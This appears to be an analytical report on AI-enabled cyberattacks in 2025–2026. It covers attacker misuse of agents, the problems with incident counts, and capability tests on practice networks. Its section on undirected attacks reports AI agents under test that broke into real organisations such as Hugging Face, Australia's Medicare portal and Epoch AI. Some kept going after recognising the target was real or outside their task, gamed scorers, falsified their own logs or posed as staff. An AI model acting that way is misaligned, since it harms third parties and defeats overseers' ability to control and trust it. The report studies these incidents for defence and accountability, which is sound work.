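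South Korea has the clearest evidence of harm. An attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code against three large banks and stole the personal data of about 67,000 people. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, based on instructions in Chinese and the use of a Chinese-made tool. The language of the instructions is the better clue, since anyone could download ARTEX. iAfrica reports that, in a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. Police who seize suspects' computers could provide evidence that no AI company controls.

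Check Point Research identified 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, 1,608 of which were still reachable from the public internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, but the researchers got into the databases of ten badly configured installations and concluded that several attackers were using ARTEX for profit.

Autumn-27 removed the original code on 8 October and denied involvement in the attacks. The removal made little difference, because other people had already copied and modified the code, and someone is selling a commercial edition. Providers can still ban accounts that connect ARTEX to their models, but attackers can get around a ban by using stolen keys. In the largest campaign that Amazon's decoy systems recorded, agents searched for keys to AI models, and the stolen keys gave them access to the models they ran on.

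### What did people still decide?

In most of these cases, people chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. The table grades each case on the published evidence. Where agents worked alone on only part of an operation, the table grades the parts separately.

| Case | Grade of AI involvement | Who vouches for it | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Assisted | Google Threat Intelligence Group and Ukraine's computer emergency team | Wrote the malware and its fixed requests |
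| GTG-20006 | Semi-autonomous, with some scheduled jobs running alone | Anthropic, with Microsoft describing the hotel method | Chose each target and adjusted the agents' instructions |
| GTG-10007 | Semi-autonomous for break-ins, autonomous for collecting public documents | Anthropic | Built the workflows and took part in intrusions inside China |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Semi-autonomous | Anthropic | Set the goals and made the extortion demands |
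| Zero-day of May 2026 | Assisted | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Planned the mass attack |
| Six-hour campaign | Semi-autonomous | Google | Prepared the agents' instructions |
| exploit_agent | Autonomous from patch to attempted break-in, unclear afterwards | Google | Built the system and possibly ran the later scripts |
| ARTEX attacks | Mostly semi-autonomous | The FBI, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and South Korean police, for different cases | Set targets and objectives, and could step in |
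| PaperCut campaign | Probably at least assisted | GreyNoise, cited by Google | Not established |

For PROMPTSTEAL, the zero-day, exploit_agent and the ARTEX attacks, investigators could examine the attackers' own code or servers. The evidence for Anthropic's cases comes mainly from its own logs, which show the attackers' work in more detail, but nobody else can check them.

### Rival claims to be the first autonomous attack

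At least three attacks could be called the first autonomous one. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, by the American law firm Paul, Weiss, summarised the claim for GTG-1002 in November 2025, calling the campaign the first reported AI-orchestrated attack at scale with minimal human involvement. The words "orchestrated", "at scale" and "minimal" all narrow the claim, and human operators still approved each move from scouting to exploitation.

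Taiwan's government then confirmed an attack in July 2026 that Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* calls near-autonomous. Over about four days, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. Most of the other cases lack public confirmation from the victim, and governments rarely disclose such intrusions. But "near-autonomous" implies that people still did some of the work, and a victim's logs may not show how much.

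Google says exploit_agent is the first case it has seen of attackers fully automating the finding and exploiting of flaws "without a human in the loop". The Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* called this the first fully autonomous AI-powered cyberattack, which is a much larger claim because finding and exploiting a flaw are only two stages of an intrusion. Google found scripts for the later stages on the same server, but a script that can steal data may still need a person to run it.

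Google's own forecast also suggests that its announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" came somewhat early. Journal de l'Économie reports that the company places the current threat at the fifth of seven stages and expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in another three to six months. If that is right, exploit_agent is an early example of simple attacks running by themselves.

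The evidence therefore best supports the modest claim that, by November 2026, at least one attacker had built a system that could go from a published patch to an attempted break-in without human approval. This was probably not the first time agents had attacked real systems without anyone approving each step, because some had done so in July during safety tests, when nobody had meant them to attack outsiders.

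## What happened when AI agents attacked real systems without being told to?

Between April and October 2026, AI agents broke into several outside organisations' systems and tried to break into others, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. These were undirected attacks, in which an agent attacks a real victim while trying to do some other job, rather than misuse, in which a person sets out to break into something and gets a model to help. Most of the agents belonged to AI companies that were training or testing them. Some had been told to hack a practice target, and others only had to look something up.

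### The July attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 11 July, OpenAI agents got into the live systems its customers rely on. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. By OpenAI's account, they ran commands on 41 of the server units that handle Hugging Face's datasets, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it to stage parts of the attack.

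Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part, but the copies in the test ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Dubach, who summarises the company's timeline, counts 17,613 recorded actions and says Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The company made the attack public on 16 July. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July,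 nine days after the agents entered the production systems.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of why the agents attacked. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

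Mistakes in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible, so the agents looked for another way to get the automated scorer to pass them. Within hours they could produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assignment. Fortune (2026) had given a different account in July, reporting that the agents wanted test answers and didn't know they were hacking.

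The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. They succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. This makes it harder to reconstruct such an attack from an agent's logs. The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". The investigators say the report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

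### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

That is about one run in 23,500. How often Claude attacked outsiders when it had the chance depends on the number of runs in which it had both an open connection and a reason to look outside. If there were only a few hundred, it attacked fairly often.

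In all three incidents, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions wrongly said Claude had no internet access. The models had their safety training but not Anthropic's usual classifiers and monitoring.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's web address matched the fictional target's name. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs in which it attacked this company, the model worked out that the system was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

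Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's network. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

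The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July and sent notices to the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Since the earliest incidents date from April, Anthropic sent at least one notice 88 days or more after the incident.

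### Google, Meta and later disclosures

Google and Meta have had similar cases. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), Google admitted on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May. The public learned of it at least 110 days after it happened, though the three companies may have heard sooner. Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into systems, apparently Meta's own, during an evaluation. Few details of either case are public, and it isn't clear whether safeguards were on or who noticed first.

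Some of these incidents may share a cause. All three of Anthropic's incidents involved practice networks run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that Irregular also tested models for OpenAI and Meta, and that some of its practice networks were connected to the internet. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agents took 19 unauthorized actions in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests.

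More cases became public in the autumn. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions an agent that altered a third party's database, which is worse for the owner than only reading it.

The most detailed case from October involves Trajectory Labs, a research company that wanted to see what agents do when a task is impossible. It asked them to get the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' logins and private test records. Some agents posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised that it was a copy and went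 back to the real one.

Epoch AI noticed the agents itself and set up a test page, which received 36,411 requests in three hours. AndreyEx describes only attempts to get in, so this appears to be a near miss. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although Epoch AI could not confirm it. If that is right, a commercial model run by an outside firm behaved much like the models in the companies' own tests. But it isn't clear which safeguards were on, and the agents were instructed never to give up, which makes this an unusual use of the model.

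### How long Australia waited to hear about Medicare

In June, an OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that the government presented to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The table uses Australian dates and adds the 1 September meeting that Mynavi News reported.

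| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets the deputy prime minister and doesn't mention it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
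| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials hear about it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The agent got in early on 19 June Australian time, so the wait for notice was 83 days. Other accounts, including the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, date the access to 18 June, which makes the wait 84 days but mixes two time zones.

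The OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health portal read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The company was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI, rather than the victim, discovered the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is investigating why government systems missed it.

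OpenAI took at least 29 days from recording the incident to sending the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable when a review covers billions of runs, but Anthropic sent its notices three days after identifying its incidents. An earlier warning, even with incomplete facts, would have let Services Australia start looking for the flaw sooner. The agency confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, even though nobody read the email for the first day and a half.

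Other public bodies besides Medicare were probably affected. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI agents attacked government and university websites without being told to. Victims who don't notice an attack depend on the developer to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to do so at the time, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

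### Security lapses, or a new kind of hazard?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to act as people intend. The models had orders to attack and false information about where they were. They used basic techniques and never pursued a goal of their own. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the incidents. Security experts also call for better operational controls in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026).

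OpenAI's record before the Hugging Face attack supports this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, an alert led staff to discover that agents were misusing an internal service during the same test, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the service. Staff made some fixes, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The agents had internet access again the next day.

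Other researchers think better controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents' conduct is good evidence for this view. Hundreds of agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their assignment, and Opus 4.7 kept going after it realised that its target was real.

The Medicare incident is the hardest to explain as a lapse in security. The agent's job was to find health statistics, so it was not in a hacking exercise that it could have confused with reality. When the site refused it, the agent looked for another way in, whereas an ordinary program that downloads public data would have stopped or returned an error. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted by Mynavi News, complained that the agent would not take no for an answer.

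The lapses explain how the agents could reach outsiders but not why they attacked them, so I think the second view is right that there is a distinct hazard. An agent can do a good deal of damage without malice if it treats a locked system as one more obstacle to its task. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

It is less certain how far this applies to the products people use. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their production safeguards would have caught or blocked the behaviour, but these incidents didn't test that claim. Impossible tasks and training for persistence probably made the agents' conduct worse, and developers can change both. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it recognised that its target was real. That is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

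### Do these attacks belong in the same record as misuse?

A single record should cover both the attacks that people direct and those that AI agents carry out without being told to, with a field for whether anyone directed the attack. The victim has the same work to do either way and often can't tell at first which kind of attack it has suffered. When Hugging Face went to law enforcement, it knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but didn't know that nobody had ordered the attack. With two records, it would probably have filed its report in the wrong one, and OpenAI's later report might have looked like a second incident.

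The field matters because misuse and undirected attacks need different remedies. After misuse, a provider can ban the account and the police can look for the person behind it. After an undirected attack, the developer has to stop the run, secure its test systems and find out what in the model's training led to the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. The law may need a different approach too. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes a proposed offence of failing to prevent such attacks, which would apply to a company that never intended an attack.

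Some cases won't be clearly "directed" or "undirected". Trajectory Labs didn't tell its agents to hack Epoch AI, but it gave them an impossible task and forbade them to stop. A criminal could use an agent to attack a company and later claim that it had acted on its own. The record should therefore include the agent's instructions, or at least identify who has seen them, and allow "unknown" as an answer. It should also note whether the model was being tested and which safeguards were on.

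## What do the counts of incidents show, and what do they miss?

Several companies, researchers and public bodies keep counts related to AI-enabled attacks. Their totals range from 59 to 7,725, mostly because they count different things. Several of the counts are growing quickly, but this can happen because people are looking harder, even if attacks haven't increased.

### What counts as one attack?

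In the autumn of 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and compromised over 100, according to Satter's *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*. This would count as one entry in a list of operations, more than 100 in a list of victims and more than 1,200 in a list of attempts. All three counts would be correct, but it would make no sense to compare a count from one kind of list with a count from another.

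Some records mix these units. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The OECD's incident monitor treats the whole study as one incident (*AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers*, 2026). It does the same with a CrowdStrike report that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% (*AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes*, 2026). (A percentage like this is hard to interpret without a starting number, since a rise from 9 attacks to 17 is also about 89%.) The monitor has a separate entry for the 2025 espionage campaign, which the 832-account study also covers, so anyone who adds up the entries may count that campaign twice.

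The AI Incident Database covers harm from AI of every kind. According to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*, the database recorded 346 incidents in 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes (faked voices, pictures or videos of people), so more than half of the total has little to do with breaking into computers. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database's editors also record published allegations without checking every claim themselves.

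The Orca AI Incident Archive, which covers the security of AI agents, held 354 records on 23 September 2026. Only 127 involved confirmed harm, while 85 were research and 70 concerned policy, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has 7,725 records because it includes research and jailbreaks alongside real attacks. The security company Manifold counts only cases in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend, and its total is 59, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

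*AI Hacking Incidents* comes closest to a list of AI-enabled attacks, because each entry is meant to be one operation in which attackers used AI.

| Record | What it counts | Total | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | Banned Claude accounts | 832, March 2025 to March 2026 | Leaves out bans with too little detail to analyse |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Published reports of operations that used AI | 289, January 2023 to 17 November 2026 | Includes deepfake fraud and failed attempts |
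| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm from any AI system | 346 in 2025 | Mostly not break-ins |
| Orca archive | Records about the security of AI agents | 354, December 2024 to 22 September 2026 | Includes research and policy news |
| Manifold's ledger | Harmful actions by agents that their operators did not intend | 59, July 2025 to September 2026 | Leaves out deliberate misuse |
| *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* | Real-world and research incidents | 7,725 | Much wider than cyberattacks |

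### What Anthropic found in 832 accounts

Guru and her co-authors chose these 832 accounts from the larger number that Anthropic banned during the year because they knew enough about them to match the users' activity to techniques in ATT&CK. Most of the activity was preparation for an attack. Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a victim's network. Agents often do this in the published case studies, which therefore make it look more common than it was among these accounts.

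The American telecoms company Verizon included some of the same results in the 2026 edition of its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Anthropic gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of data, then extended it to 12 months for its own publication, so Verizon's report isn't independent confirmation of these results.

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Conventional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. Suppose, for illustration, that each part is worth about 33 points. A criminal who gets Claude to write working malware might score 25 for threat and 30 for the model's contribution, but 0 for impact because no victim is known. These add up to 55, whereas a formula that multiplied them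 would give 0.

Addition makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, because it wants to catch that criminal before there is a victim. But it means that the number of "medium risk or higher" accounts can rise without a rise in damage. Guru and colleagues point out that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Some of the accounts may never have caused a security incident.

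The number of techniques an account used would be a poor substitute for its risk score. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it used a framework to link its techniques, and ATT&CK has no category for such a framework.

### Does an attacker's skill still matter?

Anthropic found only a weak link between attackers' skill and their risk scores. Skill is part of the score, so Anthropic removed it before comparing the two. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was r = 0.28, which means skill statistically accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Attackers at both ends of the skill range also used fairly similar numbers of techniques. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online,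 which published Anthropic's summary.

Anthropic concludes that AI now does technical work for people who lack the skill to do it. That is probably part of the explanation, and it fits what Amazon found about the attacker who broke into 600 firewalls. But every account in the study used AI, so the study can't show whether skill and risk would have been more closely linked without AI.

The way the study selected accounts may also have weakened the correlation. Anthropic is more likely to notice and ban users who are obviously skilled or make obviously dangerous requests, so the study probably leaves out many people who are low on both measures. Including them would make the correlation stronger. The most skilled attackers may be missing too, because they are better at hiding. Skill is also hard to judge from an account's activity when a model does much of the work, and errors in measuring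 it would usually make the correlation look weaker than it is.

### Could better detection explain the rise in risk?

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may have contributed. We can calculate how much detection would have had to improve to explain the whole rise.

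There were 0.50 riskier accounts for each low-risk one in the first half (33.5/66.5) and 1.28 in the second (56.1/43.9). If the real mix of attackers stayed the same, Anthropic must have become about 2.5 times better (1.28/0.50) at finding riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones.

Suppose 1,000 riskier accounts and 2,000 low-risk ones misuse Claude in each half-year. In the first half-year, Anthropic catches 10% of each group, or 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones, so about a third of the accounts it catches are riskier. If it catches 200 low-risk accounts again in the second half-year, it would have to catch about 255 riskier ones, roughly a quarter of the total, to bring the riskier share up to 56%. Catching twice as many of both kinds would leave the share unchanged.

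Detection of riskier accounts could have improved 2.5-fold relative to low-risk ones, but that would be a large change from one half-year to the next. A mixture of better detection and a real change seems more likely. For example, if relative detection improved by 50%, the corrected odds would be 1.28/1.5, or 0.85. The real share would then have risen from 33.5% to about 46%, assuming the first figure was accurate.

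Anthropic might also have scored accounts higher in the second half because its investigators described them more fully. But fuller descriptions would probably have included more techniques, and the median account used 16 in both halves.

Anthropic also says that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a change in the riskier share can't show this. The share could rise while the total fell, if the number of low-risk accounts fell faster than the number of riskier ones. A repeat of the study would also be hard to compare with the first, because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to look for the behaviour it found in the riskiest accounts. The updated classifiers would probably catch more of these accounts even if attackers behaved as before.

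### Who keeps the list of 289 attacks?

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter about security and AI, keeps a list of attacks called *AI Hacking Incidents*. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) says he had been building it for a few weeks and admits that it has missed some attacks and got others wrong. On 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 200 attacks, two and a half times as many as 2025.

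The list grades the evidence for each entry as confirmed, strong or suspected. "Confirmed" means that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. "Strong" means that a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. "Suspected" means that the evidence is thin or second-hand, which includes attackers' own boasts. The list has 146 confirmed entries, 110 strong and 33 suspected.

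An attack can be graded "confirmed" on the provider's statement alone. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed attacks do not. These reports may well be true, but a reader could easily take "confirmed" to mean that outsiders had checked the claim, when the grade mainly describes how directly someone observed the AI.

The list's definition of an attack is also quite broad. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces, as do at least ten of the 27 for 2024, judging by their titles. They include a romance scam and several failed attempts to impersonate chief executives. Criminals did use AI in these cases, but the cases are little evidence of whether AI can break into a network, so comparisons between years on that question are better made without them.

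The share of cases in which AI ran at least part of the attack is more informative than the total number of cases, because extra attention to AI-enabled attacks in general would raise the total without changing the share. That share rose from none of the 27 cases from 2024 to 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%).

Extra publicity for autonomous attacks in particular would raise their share of the count. The odds that a listed attack was autonomous rose from 13/67 (0.19) in 2025 to 79/98 (0.81) in 2026, so publicity would have had to favour such attacks about four times as strongly in 2026 to explain the whole change. They became more newsworthy after Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 in November 2025, but a fourfold change in publicity alone still seems unlikely, especially since investigators recovered the agents' own logs in some of the 2026 cases. Anthropic's study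 supports the same conclusion, though it isn't fully independent evidence, because lists like Miessler's also draw on Anthropic's reports.

### Is AI behind the rise in exploited flaws?

Google's figures count software flaws, whether or not AI was involved. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) says that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. According to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026), monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited 141 flaws over those eight months (about 18 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month).

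The increase in zero-days is less steady. OhmyNews' *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI* reports that attackers exploited an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged 9.4. August would then account for more than half of the increase over the previous year's rate, which makes these figures weak evidence of a trend.

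These figures don't show that AI caused the increase. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that disclosures and exploitation both nearly doubled between January and August. If so, attackers exploited about the same share of disclosed flaws as before, and exploitation could have risen simply because they had more flaws to choose from. Defenders may have used AI to find many of the extra flaws, but that is different from attackers using it to break in.

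Google attributes the rise in exploitation to attackers turning high-risk flaws into working attacks faster, rather than to a large number of new zero-days. This explanation is reasonable and fits what exploit_agent did with published patches. A count of how many of the 141 exploited flaws involved AI would be much stronger evidence.

In March 2026, Google's Mandiant unit wrote that it did not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Miessler lists 80 AI-enabled attacks for 2025. Both can be right, because he counts an attack if AI did any of the work, while Mandiant was judging whether AI caused the breaches.

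### Estimating the attacks that nobody has listed

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show roughly how many cases are missing from both. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose that one list contains 60 attacks, another contains 50, and 10 attacks appear on both. The first list includes 10 of the second list's 50 attacks, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all attacks, the total is 60 / 0.2 = 300. The two lists contain 100 different attacks between them, so an estimated 200 are missing from both.

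The method assumes that each list's editor finds cases independently. Suppose the second list's editor copies another 15 attacks from the first. The second list now has 65 entries, 25 of which are also on the first. The estimate falls to 60 × 65 / 25 = 156, and the number of missing attacks falls from 200 to 56, because the copied entries make the first list look more complete than it is. But the editor hasn't found any new attacks, so 200 are still missing from both lists.

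Copying of this kind does happen. *AI Hacking Incidents* has 31 entries whose only source is an incident database. MIT's *incident view* is a language model's classification of reports from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would mean comparing a list with itself. Lists can also overlap too much without any copying. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both include the 2025 espionage campaign because the press covered Anthropic's announcement. Attacks that make headlines get onto every list, which makes the estimate too low.

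Other problems make the estimate too high. Security companies give the same hacking group different names, so an editor may not realise that two entries describe the same attack. If the editor recognised only 5 of the 10 shared attacks as matches, the estimate would double to 600. Lists that cover different places also overlap less. A list of bans from Claude and a list of bans from Gemini might share almost no cases even if each company caught most of the misuse of its own model.

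Some of these errors raise the estimate, others lower it, and nobody knows their size, so the method can't yet give a reliable number of AI-enabled attacks. It could become useful if two groups searched separately, used the same definition and recorded where they found each case. Even then, the estimate would leave out attacks that neither group could have found.

### Which attacks go unseen?

A provider sees only what attackers do with its own models. Anthropic's 832 accounts can show how some attackers used Claude, but not how popular Claude is among attackers. The hacker who targeted online shops apparently used both Claude Code and DeepSeek's models, so Anthropic could have seen only part of that campaign.

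Attacks that use open-weight models or agent frameworks are much harder to count, and investigators mostly learn about them when the attacker makes a mistake. The researcher Snorre Fagerland discovered the attacks on online shops while scanning the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source agent platform. Satter reports that Fagerland found about two dozen copies in malicious use. This kind of search can't find attackers who protect their copies with a password.

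Miessler also keeps an index of 154 open-source agent frameworks for hacking, and has found evidence that 14 have been used in real attacks. Attackers may have ignored the other 140, or may have used some without being detected.

Victims often can't tell from their logs whether AI was involved, so a company can report a break-in accurately without knowing that it belongs on one of these lists. Even when people know AI was involved, they often leave out details such as the model. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists no model for 170 of its 289 attacks. According to IT Brew, Manifold found that only 12% of the disclosures it studied gave the exact model and version, although those cases often involved companies' own agents.

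Investigators who have only the attacker's code must often judge from its style whether AI wrote it, and a careful attacker can remove the comments that suggest it did. This evidence may also become less useful as AI-written code becomes more common. Ordinary programmers now write a lot of code with AI, and criminals copy their code. If most malware eventually contains some AI-written code, nearly every attack will count as AI-assisted, and the total will no longer distinguish AI-enabled attacks from others.

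A security company has much more reason to write about an agent that broke into a bank than about a criminal who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in a phishing email. Lists of published reports therefore probably understate the number of AI-enabled attacks and overstate the share in which AI carried out most of the attack. Miessler compiled his list in late 2026, so he may also have missed older attacks whose investigators had no reason to look for AI or mention it.

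Counts for the most recent months are always incomplete because disclosure takes time. In the cases Manifold studied, companies disclosed the incident a median of 70 days after the agent's first action. If that also applied to other attacks, one that began on 8 September would have had only an even chance of being public by 17 November. The real delay is probably longer, because Manifold could measure it only for cases that companies had already disclosed. An apparent fall in attacks over the last two or three months of any list may therefore disappear once late reports arrive.

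## How serious is the threat at present?

In tests, the strongest models can now take over a small company network without human help. The attackers that investigators have caught mostly used weaker models, and people usually chose the targets and stepped in at important points. Judging the present threat requires working out why this gap between tests and known attacks exists and how long it is likely to last.

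### A 32-step attack on a practice network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. The network has about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Older tests mostly used short puzzles with one weakness each, whereas a real intruder also has to use information from one machine to get into the next.

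In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit.

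In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that it was better at this range. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six times or more about as often. But the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range focuses on industrial control systems, and no model had completed it before.

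Other models soon caught up, and by August four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The evaluators had turned off these models' system-level safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

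The range is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts inside it, nobody watches for intruders, no security software interferes, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI also built in a route to the end. It therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but it can't say how the model would do against a well-defended one. In May, AISI was still working on adding active defences to its tests.

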